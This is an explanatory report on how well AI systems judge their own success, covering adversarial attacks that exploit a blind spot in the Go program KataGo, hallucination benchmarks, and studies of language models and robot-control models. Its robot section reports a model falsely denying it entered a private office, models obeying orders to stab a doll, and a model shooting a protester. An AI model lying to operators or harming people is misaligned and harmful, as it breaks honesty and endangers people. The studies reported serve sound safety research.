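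For most of a typical game that it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then fell sharply, often one move before the capture. If a 99% estimate had been accurate, KataGo would have lost about one game in 100, but it lost about 97 in 100 against this attacker. The attacker's estimates changed more slowly and were less extreme, even though it was a much weaker player.

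People could use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from records of the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would normally be almost certain to win. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, users gennan and lightvector discuss the same weakness, and the thread mentions a middling amateur who reported exploiting it. Other players used it against several more top Go programs.

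More search made KataGo harder to beat but still left it vulnerable. The attacker won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

Retraining had a similar result. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small fraction of its training games from positions that contained the ring. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it could win again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against later versions of KataGo. The team's *Beyond the Board* also gives a result for the December 2023 version with more search.

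| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before retraining | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |

Someone willing to train a new attacker could still beat KataGo more than half the time, even after it had been retrained against the ring for more than a year. The rise to 56% doesn't mean that KataGo had become weaker, because the researchers used different attackers for different versions.

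Tseng and colleagues tried two further defences. They put a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other. The final defender usually beat the earlier attackers, but the final attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, and it lost 78% of games to a ring attack. KataGo's type of network is therefore unlikely to be the cause. The researchers suspect self-play, because a program that only faces copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

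The defences did make attacks harder to develop, and they worked well against any attack that stayed the same. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually solve the problem. KataGo has changed since then. Its release notes, up to KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), include an optional feature from October 2025 that helps the program remember a blind spot once a user has led it to the right move. They don't list a fix for ring-shaped groups, but the developers release new networks separately, and one of those may have improved. Nobody appears to have published a newer test of the same kind, so it is unclear whether the latest networks still have the weakness.

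### How often would such a blind spot matter?

KataGo shows that a system can have superhuman skill and still miss a decisive error, even when its training includes predicting success. It is much weaker evidence about how common such errors are. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. They found the ring attack by training a program to look for weaknesses. The attack's 97% win rate therefore applies to opponents who steer the game towards this weakness, and is little evidence of how often KataGo fails in ordinary play.

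Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but there are also reasons to expect them to be less vulnerable than other AI systems. The researchers chose KataGo because they thought it would be unusually hard to beat. Go has fixed rules and a limited number of legal moves, and every training game includes an opponent trying to win. A self-driving car meets far more kinds of situation on the street, and most of the people there aren't trying to make it fail.

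Rare blind spots can still matter when a system is in constant use. Suppose a driving system has a blind spot that comes up by chance in one trip per million. A fleet that makes 100 million trips a year would encounter it about 100 times. Whether anyone got hurt would depend on how serious the error was and whether something else stopped the car. If someone learned how to trigger the error deliberately, the one-in-a-million figure would no longer apply.

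The Go case also tests only part of self-monitoring, because KataGo could not pause safely or hand a difficult position to anyone else. A robot with those options might do better, but only if something alerted it in time, and KataGo's forecast often changed one move before the loss. Developers can look for these failures before release with the same kind of deliberate search, which found weaknesses that years of public play had missed.

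## How well do the most capable models judge themselves?

Language models can often tell easier tasks from harder ones, but nearly all those tested overestimate how often they will succeed. Tests of factual knowledge cover the newest models and measure how often a model guesses when it should decline to answer. In studies of longer tasks, researchers ask models to estimate their chance of success, but the newest commercial models in these studies are about a year old.

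### Guessing on factual questions

Leading models range from almost never guessing when they don't know a fact to guessing more than half the time. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of short facts from fields such as law, health and engineering, which models take without web access or other tools. An AI program wrote the original 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers filtered them to keep the test hard for leading models (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*).

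The instructions tell the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than being wrong. Another model then marks each answer. One question asks for the energy content of a kind of coke made from coal, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so 25 is partly right and 28.0 is wrong. If the model being tested replies that it would need to check a reliable table, the question counts as not attempted.

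Artificial Analysis then calculates a "hallucination rate", which leaves out every question that the model answered correctly:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

In autumn 2026, this rate varied widely among the strongest models. Two 2026 articles from Artificial Analysis give 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*) and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). Google's models did much better. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' page for the current version of the test, gives 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

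Only Claude Fable 5.2 gave a larger share of right answers than GPT-6.2 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra's high rate is not a sign of ignorance. GPT-6.2 Astra also leads Artificial Analysis' early test of how well language models can understand, plan and act in the physical world. It is therefore a good example of a highly skilled model with a poor record of declining to answer.

The 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. This rate can rise when a model learns more. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 20 and declines 30. Its rate is 40% (20 out of 50). If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises to 67% (20 out of 30), although it makes as many errors as before.

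For this reason, the rate is most useful alongside the test's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' page, at 54, and Claude Opus 5.5 is next at 48. We can use these scores and the hallucination rates to work out roughly how each model answered.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
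|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 65% |
| Wrong | 5% | 17% |
| Partly right or not attempted | 37% | 17% |
| Net score | 54 | 48 |
| Wrong answers per right answer | 0.08 | 0.27 |

Claude Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it makes almost four times as many errors. Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one. A penalty of 9 suits a job where a failure is much worse than a missed success. With that penalty, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 18 on the same answers, and Claude Opus 5.5 would score about −91.

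A very low rate doesn't prove good self-monitoring either, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. On an earlier version of the test's page, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate as 1%, for a small model called MiniCPM5-1B. Gemini 4 Argon is far more capable, but its 4% rate and its absence from the top three net scores mean that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It may have declined some questions it could have answered.

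The test also records only whether a model answers or declines, not how confident it is. That decision depends on how well the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones and on how much confidence it requires before answering. A model that can tell them apart very well but requires little confidence would guess often, and so might a model that can't tell them apart. The hallucination rate alone can't distinguish between these two models.

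Other measures called "hallucination rate" can give very different figures. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same line, first gave a rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% about three hours later. The same model's rate on AA-Omniscience was 51%. A test with easier questions, or one that counts errors as a share of all answers, will produce a much lower number.

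Even Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes the AA-Omniscience test, gave right answers more weight than avoiding hallucinations in version 5 of its Intelligence Index. The share of right answers on the test made up 10% of a model's total score, and avoiding hallucinations made up 5%.

### Predicting success before starting

A machine in a physical role has to decide whether to attempt a task, which is different from deciding whether to state a fact. The closest well-studied equivalent for language models is programming, where automatic tests can check whether the code works. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments of this kind on models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families.

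Their first experiment used 1,140 short Python programming tasks. The researchers asked each model to estimate its chance of solving each task in a single attempt, and separately had it try the task. They warned the model that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake, but did not tell it to avoid overconfidence.

Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning their estimates discriminated better than chance between tasks they would complete and tasks they would fail. Within the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and discrimination seemed to improve. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, but most Claude models discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models.

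The second experiment offered a model nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. If the model accepted, it earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. It could decline at no cost. The model learned the result of each contract it accepted, and the full history stayed in the conversation. According to the instructions, accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence, and the model should be more careful afterwards.

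Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that every model faced the same odds. They found 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, then built all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks. They adjusted the tasks for two models that came out later. Accepting or declining every contract earns nothing on average. A model that knew exactly what it could do would earn an average of $4.50 over nine contracts.

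Experience helped some models much more than others, and the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved the most. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far too many contracts at first, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, which is the right proportion, and its profits rose as a result. GPT-4.1 went through the same successes and failures, yet its estimates and decisions barely changed, and its average profit stayed near zero. Every model still predicted on average that it would succeed more than half the time, even after half of its past tasks had been beyond its ability.

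The models that earned more had mostly become more cautious about accepting contracts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's AUROC did not improve over the nine contracts, and most other models' rose only slightly. Several smaller models became worse at ranking the tasks. Some models therefore learned from feedback to take fewer risks, but learned little about which risks to take.

### Why sensible decisions still lost money

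The contract experiment separates bad estimates from bad decisions. Each contract earns $1 for success and loses $1 for failure, so a model that maximizes average profit should accept any contract it thinks has more than a 50% chance of success. Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance of success for every task it can do and 70% for every task it can't. It ranks the tasks perfectly but accepts them all, because both estimates exceed 50%.

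On average this model earns $4.50 on the tasks it can do and loses $4.50 on the others, so it breaks even. It had predicted an average success rate of 80%, which would have earned it $5.40. Each decision was right according to the model's own estimates, but half of them lost a dollar. If it had accepted only contracts where it estimated its chance of success above 80%, it would have earned the full $4.50 without any improvement in its estimates.

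Barkan and colleagues tested whether real models decided in this consistent way by looking for the confidence level at which each model switched from declining to accepting. They let this threshold vary with how much the model had already won or lost. A single threshold at each level of winnings or losses correctly predicted nearly all the decisions, so the models were approximately rational in this sense.

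The thresholds also show how much a model dislikes losses. At the threshold, accepting and declining should be equally attractive. If u(w) is the value of having w dollars and p is the threshold, then:

$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

For example, we can set the value of having nothing at 0 and of having $1 at 1. If a model with no winnings requires 80% confidence, the equation gives −4 for the value of being $1 in debt (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0). Losing a dollar then matters four times as much as gaining one. Barkan and colleagues repeated this calculation at each level of winnings and found that every model was risk-averse.

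This aversion partly made up for the overconfidence. A model that requires 80% confidence will avoid many bad contracts, even if it has no chance of succeeding at those it rates at 70%. The aversion also explains how a small fall in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stated confidence could greatly reduce the number of contracts it accepted, since many estimates could drop below a high threshold at once.

Calling these decisions "rational" requires some caution, because the models had to give their estimate and decision in the same reply, with the estimate first. A model that had just written a low number may have declined only to be consistent with it. The experiment shows that decisions matched estimates when models had to state both, but it is weaker evidence that a model uses such an estimate when nobody asks for one.

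Real tasks would also be harder to sort. The researchers chose only tasks that every model solved or every model failed, leaving out those that some models solved and others didn't. The $4.50 ideal depends on certainty about which tasks are possible, which no machine in an unpredictable workplace could have.

### Confidence during and after the work

Most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested did not judge their chances of success better after examining a problem and starting work on it, although the researchers had expected an improvement. Their third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model fixes real faults in existing software. Each model could take up to 70 actions, such as running a command, and estimated its chances again after each one. The researchers told the models that accurate estimates mattered more than success.

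All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. At first they got better at telling successes from failures, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete. Their confidence then rose slowly on tasks they would fail, which left them worse at telling the two apart than when they started. Most of the OpenAI models got somewhat better at telling successes from failures, but only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models in the experiment, became much less overconfident.

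The models that could reason at length before acting were no better than the others at predicting success, and sometimes worse, even though the extra reasoning might have given them a chance to notice mistakes. The ten models also gave a final estimate after submitting their work, but only four had final estimates that were significantly better than their first at separating successes from failures.

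Kaddour and colleagues found that later models were similarly poor at judging themselves on 100 harder tasks from a test called SWE-bench Pro. A second copy of each model estimated the chance that the first copy would succeed. They also tried asking the second copy to look for bugs in the finished work before it gave its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
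| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the task | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the task | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline result is that Gemini 3 Pro's estimates after the task put its chance of success at 77% on average, but it succeeded only 22% of the time, a gap of 55 points. Its estimates before the task were even further off, averaging 99%, so it could have marked very few tasks as doubtful. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher.

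All three models seemed slightly worse at telling successes from failures when they saw the finished work. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant by itself, and several of the AUROC values could be no better than chance. A finished change can look plausible and still be wrong. In one case, the copy that had seen only the problem estimated a 45% chance of success and named a detail that would be hard to get right. The copy that saw the finished change estimated 82%, and the change failed.

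Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the task to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. The estimates of Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models rose instead. Confidence in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment fell by similar amounts whether the attempt later succeeded or failed, so the drop gave little warning of failure. Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrast. Barkan and colleagues used easier tasks and asked the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer.

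Asking reviewers to look for bugs lowered their average estimates of success by 12 to 15 points. In one task, a one-line change meant to add an identifier to a library's search results failed. An ordinary reviewer had found the change plausible and given it an 85% chance of success. A reviewer told to look for bugs had given it 25%, because it noticed that a later step would remove the identifier.

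This kind of discovery may account for only part of the improvement. For GPT-5.2-Codex, looking for bugs reduced confidence nearly as much on successful work (11 points) as on failed work (12 points). Kaddour and colleagues found that relabelling the model's ordinary estimates would have corrected the average far more effectively. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidence fell more on the failures. That would make their estimates better at separating failure from success, but with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance. Looking for bugs also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

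When models share the same optimism, their agreement is poor evidence that a task will succeed, even if they come from different companies. Before the work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models looked for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

The exact percentages in both studies may not apply to the models that people use in late 2026. The newest models in Barkan and colleagues' experiments are GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, and those in Kaddour and colleagues' study are only slightly newer. Barkan and colleagues also had to turn off hidden reasoning in their first two experiments, because a model could otherwise use it to solve a short task before estimating its chances of success.

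### Does self-judgement improve with capability?

On factual questions, the most capable models have mostly become better at judging themselves over the past year. When Jackson and colleagues introduced AA-Omniscience in November 2025, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8. Gemini 4 Carbon scored much higher, at 54, even though Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy and most models score lower on the new version.

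Individual companies have also greatly reduced their models' hallucination rates. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor to 51% for Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Argon on the newer questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) lists fewer hallucinations as one of the main reasons for that model's higher overall score, so restraint and capability can evidently improve together.

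The most capable models don't always judge themselves well. Gemini 4 Carbon scores well above Gemini 4 Argon on the Intelligence Index but guesses more often when it doesn't know. GPT-6.2 Astra outranks both and guesses far more often than either. Jackson and colleagues had already found in 2025 that a model's general ability was a poor guide to its hallucination rate. GPT-5 tied for the most right answers, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right and had a hallucination rate of 26%. A buyer who chose on general ability alone could easily end up with a model that often guesses when it doesn't know.

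The most recent evidence on longer tasks comes from *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), which tested three models on jobs that involve typing commands into a computer, such as configuring a server or repairing a program. GLM-5.2 is among the strongest large models whose developers have published their internal settings. Qwen3.5-9B is small enough to run on a consumer device, and Tmax-9B is a version of it trained further for this kind of work.

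Before attempting a task, each model read the description and estimated its chance of success five times, and the researchers averaged the estimates. The model then attempted each task up to 32 times, which gives a much better measure of its true chances than a single attempt. The tasks came from an easier set of 100, called TBLite, and a harder set of 89, called Terminal-Bench 2.1.

All three models were overconfident on both sets, by 13 to 41 percentage points. The predicted failure rates in the table are calculated from the success rates and gaps that the researchers report.

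| Tasks and model | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap in points | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite, GLM-5.2 | 14% | 27% | 13 | 1.9 |
| TBLite, Tmax-9B | 23% | 45% | 22 | 2.0 |
| TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B | 20% | 58% | 38 | 2.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.2 | 23% | 38% | 15 | 1.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B | 45% | 69% | 24 | 1.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 78% | 41 | 2.1 |

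The strongest model has the smallest gap on both sets, and the weakest has the largest. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a model that succeeds 73% of the time can be overconfident by at most 27 points, while one that succeeds 42% of the time can be overconfident by up to 58. As a model gets better at a task, its overconfidence tends to shrink even if its estimates stay the same.

The ratio in the last column avoids this problem and shows much less benefit from capability. GLM-5.2 and Tmax-9B both failed about twice as often as they predicted on the easier tasks. On the harder ones, GLM-5.2's ratio was slightly worse. Twice as many failures as expected is a serious error for someone who has to plan for them, whether they expected 14 or 23 in 100.

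Between the two small models, the additional training raised the success rate on the easier tasks by about 13 points and lowered the average estimate by only about 3, so most of the reduction in overconfidence came from greater skill. On the harder tasks, lower estimates accounted for about 7 of the 17 points of reduction, so the training may also have improved the model's judgement somewhat.

All the models adjusted their estimates to difficulty. Their success rates fell on the harder set, and their estimates fell by most of that amount, so overconfidence grew by only two or three points. The estimates were less reliable on individual tasks. On one, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 completed 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B completed none.

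Capability helped more clearly when the models judged completed attempts. Suvarna and colleagues had each model score 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at the same task, then checked whether the attempt with the highest score had succeeded. On the easier tasks, picking at random would find a successful attempt 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would find one 85% of the time. GLM-5.2 picked a successful attempt 65% of the time, compared with 54% for Qwen3.5-9B and 55% for Tmax-9B.

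GLM-5.2 kept this advantage when it judged its own attempts, but its lead was small on the harder tasks, where it closed 52% of the gap between random choice and perfect judgement, compared with 44% and 47% for the small models. The attempts included the computer's responses to each command, such as error messages. A model may need some skill to use such evidence, which is one reason to expect some improvement as models advance.

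Barkan and colleagues' results are mixed. Estimates improved steadily in newer Claude models, and more capable models generally learned more from the contracts. However, Claude Opus 4 did worse on the contracts than all the Sonnet models. Kaddour and colleagues also saw no clear pattern, though they had only three models.

The strongest evidence is that more capable models tend to be less overconfident on a fixed set of tasks, largely because they fail less often. Some are also better at spotting failures. But greater capability doesn't reliably bring these improvements, and the large differences between companies suggest that training choices matter a great deal. People also give more capable models harder jobs. If a model succeeds as rarely on those jobs as its predecessor did on easier ones, much of the apparent improvement could disappear.

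A convincing test would compare old and new models on tasks where they succeed equally often. None of these studies does that, and none of the task studies includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 models. Better self-knowledge could also help a model that was trying to cause harm.

### Are people any better?

People are often overconfident too, so a machine that judges itself poorly is not necessarily worse than the person it replaces. Barkan and colleagues did not test people, but they describe two comparisons by others. Cash and colleagues (2025) asked people and language models to predict their success on trivia questions and on interpreting hand-drawn pictures. The models' predictions were usually about as accurate as people's, or more accurate. The models also told their successes from their failures about as well as those Barkan and colleagues tested on programming.

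Xu and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with results from psychology and found that the models' calibration varied less with difficulty than people's does. They and a second group also found that many models are more overconfident after answering than before. Similarly, models became more confident during long programming tasks.

These results are a fair objection to treating overconfidence as a defect peculiar to AI, but they are less informative about physical work. Trivia players are ordinary people answering miscellaneous questions. A crane operator or surgeon has had years of practice and feedback in one job, and may know the limits of that skill much better than one would expect from trivia results.

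Averages also hide large differences between people. Barkan and colleagues cite Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015) as evidence that a small minority are quite well calibrated, though most people aren't. They suggest comparing models with this minority. For a dangerous job, an employer can select and train people who know when to stop, so the people doing the work are a better standard than the general public. Comparing such people with a model on long programming tasks would be expensive. In a physical job, a fair comparison should also count how often the person and the model each stopped in time.

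## What happens when these models control robots?

Language models now control robots with some skill, but they make mistakes in that role that they rarely make when given a written description of the same situation. Vision-language-action models, which developers train specifically to move robots, assign probabilities to their movements that are often a poor guide to whether an attempt will succeed. Nearly all the evidence on both points comes from simulation.

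### General-purpose models with a robot

In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not operate an off-the-shelf robot dog by itself because it got stuck trying to connect to it. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) found in *Project Fetch* that Claude Opus 4.7 needed no human help and was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at the tasks the teams had completed. The teams were Anthropic employees with no expertise in robotics, so the result falls well short of superhuman skill, and Ilie and colleagues stress that language models have not solved robotics.

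*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's good behaviour in text carries over to a robot. The researchers concede that forecasts of household robots have been too optimistic for decades; in 1983, one analyst put the real market ten years away. But they also cite recent work in which OpenAI's Astra, which wasn't built for robots, handled objects better than the best vision-language-action models (VLAs).

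Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. Each scenario had a text version, in which the model read a description and replied, and a version in which it controlled a simulated robot in the same situation. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but did much worse with the robot. The researchers say this is because the models often failed to understand their environment. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, despite knowing or suspecting that it had.

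The knife result looks like a failure to grasp the situation. When a written description mentions a toddler, the model only has to conclude that toddlers shouldn't have knives. A model controlling a robot must work out for itself who is there and what the robot is carrying, and connect the two in the middle of an errand. It can fail at this even if it would correctly answer a direct question about toddlers and knives.

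Such a mistake is also hard for the model to catch. If it has mistaken the toddler for an adult, the errand looks ordinary and it has no reason to stop. The figure of 30 in 100, which counts harmful outcomes, is evidence of a weakness that text tests miss, but it doesn't measure how sure Haiku 5.5 was that it was doing the right thing.

The office result is a failure to report honestly, because Fable 5.1 denied entering the office despite having at least some indication that it had. Better cameras would not fix that. An operator who asks a robot what it did, perhaps to decide whether to send it out again, would get a false answer even though the robot's own monitoring had partly worked.

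In some of the 62 runs the model knew it had entered the office, and in others it only suspected that it had. A model that only suspects this could truthfully reply that it may have. A flat denial expresses more certainty than the model has, as does guessing at a fact when it should decline to answer.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that they designed the experiments to bring out failures, so the percentages are not estimates of how often a household robot would do these things. Each figure has a sampling error of about 10 points either way, which covers only repeats of the same simulated scene. The comparison between text and robot is more informative than either percentage because the models and situations were the same in both. It suggests that a developer who tests a model only in text could greatly overestimate its safety in a physical role.

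### Willingness to do harm

Some widely reported robot tests instead measure whether a model will do harm when it is able to. In RoboHarm, published on 18 September 2026, the independent testing organisation Robocurve gave three models control of real two-armed robots and told them to do dangerous things. Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, counts 22 refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them by one model on one task.

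爱范儿's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes the five tasks, which included stabbing a baby doll, pushing a screwdriver into a toaster and putting a canister of compressed gas on a stove. Each model received each instruction 20 times. GPT-6 Astra attempted the task in 97% of its trials, and 62% of those attempts succeeded. Claude Fable 5.1 refused in 20% of its trials and attempted the task in the rest. MolmoAct2, an open vision-language-action model, never refused but completed the task in only 6% of its trials.

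RoboHarm measured how often models obeyed explicit orders to carry out dangerous tasks with a robot arm, and one model did so 97% of the time. Leong (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times*, overstates this result by reporting that leading models "prefer" to carry out such tasks up to 97% of the time. Obedience also does not imply poor self-knowledge. GPT-6 Astra completed the stabbing in 17 of 20 trials, so a confident forecast of success would have been quite accurate. Better self-monitoring would not have made the arm safer here, because the task itself was dangerous.

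In another test, *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) put five models in control of a simulated delivery robot whose tools included a gun, without ordering them to harm anyone. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs, then continued the delivery. In a different scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was attacking a warehouse worker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. The models differ in when they treat force as justified, and a model could make a terrible choice about that even if it estimated its own accuracy with the gun perfectly.

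*LEASH* (Huang, 2026) introduces RoboRisk, a benchmark with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on physical robots. Some tasks test whether a model refuses a dangerous request, while others test whether it repairs an unsafe plan or copes with a hazard that appears after it has started. Six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, generally had high harm rates. The tasks where a hazard appears partway through come closest to testing self-monitoring, because the model has to notice that its plan is no longer safe. However, an overall harm rate doesn't distinguish a model that misses such a hazard from one that obeys a dangerous request.

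### Reading confidence from a VLA's movements

An evaluator can at least ask a chat model how confident it is. According to Zollo and Zemel, current vision-language-action models (VLAs) can't be expected to answer such questions, so an evaluator has to calculate their confidence from the probabilities behind each movement.

OpenVLA, a widely studied VLA, produces seven tokens at each step, six for the arm and one for the gripper. The average that Zollo and Zemel use as its confidence at step t is therefore:

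$$c_t = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7} \max_k\, p_{t,k}^{(d)}$$

Here d is one of the seven tokens, k is a possible value for it, and p is the probability the model assigns to that value. The robot uses the most probable value of each token.

Suppose OpenVLA gives 90% to its choice for six of the tokens and 20% to its choice of how far to turn the wrist. The average is 80%, which sounds fairly safe. The lowest value is 20%, which would be a good reason to stop if the wrist matters for this grasp. Zollo and Zemel compared several ways of combining the probabilities, and the average had the lowest calibration error overall. However, MolmoAct, an earlier relative of MolmoAct2, did better with the lowest value, and UniVLA did better with the highest. A robot's "confidence" therefore depends partly on how the evaluator combines the probabilities.

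There is some reason to expect this figure to track success, because a VLA tends to give high probability to its movements in situations like those in its training data, where it is also more likely to succeed. Low probability can be a sign that the instruction is ambiguous or the scene unfamiliar. Zollo and Zemel tested how closely the figure tracks success in practice.

### Does a more successful robot judge itself better?

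The experiments used LIBERO, a simulated set of household tasks, and four VLAs that other researchers had already trained on it. The tasks come in four groups: Object (put a named item in a basket), Spatial (pick up the bowl in a given place), Goal (open a drawer, for example) and LIBERO-10, which includes tasks with two parts. Each group has 10 tasks, and each task has 50 starting arrangements, for a total of 500 trials per group. The table gives each model's success rate and then its expected calibration error, based on its confidence before the first movement.

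| | Object | Spatial | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 88%, 0.06 | 83%, 0.09 | 76%, 0.15 | 53%, 0.38 |
| MolmoAct | 94%, 0.05 | 86%, 0.11 | 85%, 0.13 | 77%, 0.18 |
| UniVLA | 96%, 0.08 | 97%, 0.16 | 96%, 0.12 | 93%, 0.13 |
| NORA | 96%, 0.21 | 89%, 0.10 | 88%, 0.07 | 67%, 0.18 |

For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, higher success went with better calibration. UniVLA and NORA showed no such pattern, and NORA's calibration was worst on the tasks it did best. Zollo and Zemel suggest, but did not test, that the models' design may explain the difference. Each OpenVLA or MolmoAct token stands for a particular direction of movement. UniVLA and NORA instead produce compressed codes that another step turns into movement, so a token's probability may be less closely related to the outcome.

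As with the language models, part of the pattern for OpenVLA and MolmoAct is arithmetic, because a robot that fails less has less room for overconfidence. Zollo and Zemel tested this by replacing every estimate with the model's average for that group of tasks, and found that the arithmetic explained only part of the relationship.

ECE also doesn't show whether a robot is too confident or not confident enough. NORA failed only 4% of the Object tasks, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.04 of its ECE of 0.21, and underconfidence must account for the rest. An operator who trusted NORA's confidence estimates would stop it far too often, which wastes time but is less dangerous than stopping it too rarely.

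To be useful, a robot's stated confidence should predict success better than quoting its past success rate every time. The two can be compared using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Always quoting the true success rate p gives an expected score of p(1 − p).

On the Object tasks, OpenVLA's confidence had a Brier score of 0.108 (lower is better), while stating its 88% success rate as the confidence on every attempt would have scored 0.106. On LIBERO-10, its confidence scored 0.398, while stating its 53% success rate every time would have scored 0.249. Zollo and Zemel report results for 22 combinations of model and task group, including compressed versions of OpenVLA. In all 22, the robot's own confidence scored worse than stating the success rate every time.

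This comparison is a little harsh because it assumes that an operator already has a record for exactly these tasks, which isn't the case in new conditions. The Brier score also penalises bad calibration, so a robot could score poorly and still rank its attempts in a useful order. Even so, an operator who had a record had no reason to prefer the raw figure to it.

### How confidence changes during an attempt

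A robot can often move a little and look again before it does anything risky. Zollo and Zemel therefore measured OpenVLA's confidence at 100 points between the start and end of each attempt. Calibration improved sharply until about halfway, then levelled off or got worse, in some cases returning almost to its starting level. The difference in confidence between successful and failed attempts was also largest around the middle and shrank towards the end. UniVLA's calibration followed a similar pattern.

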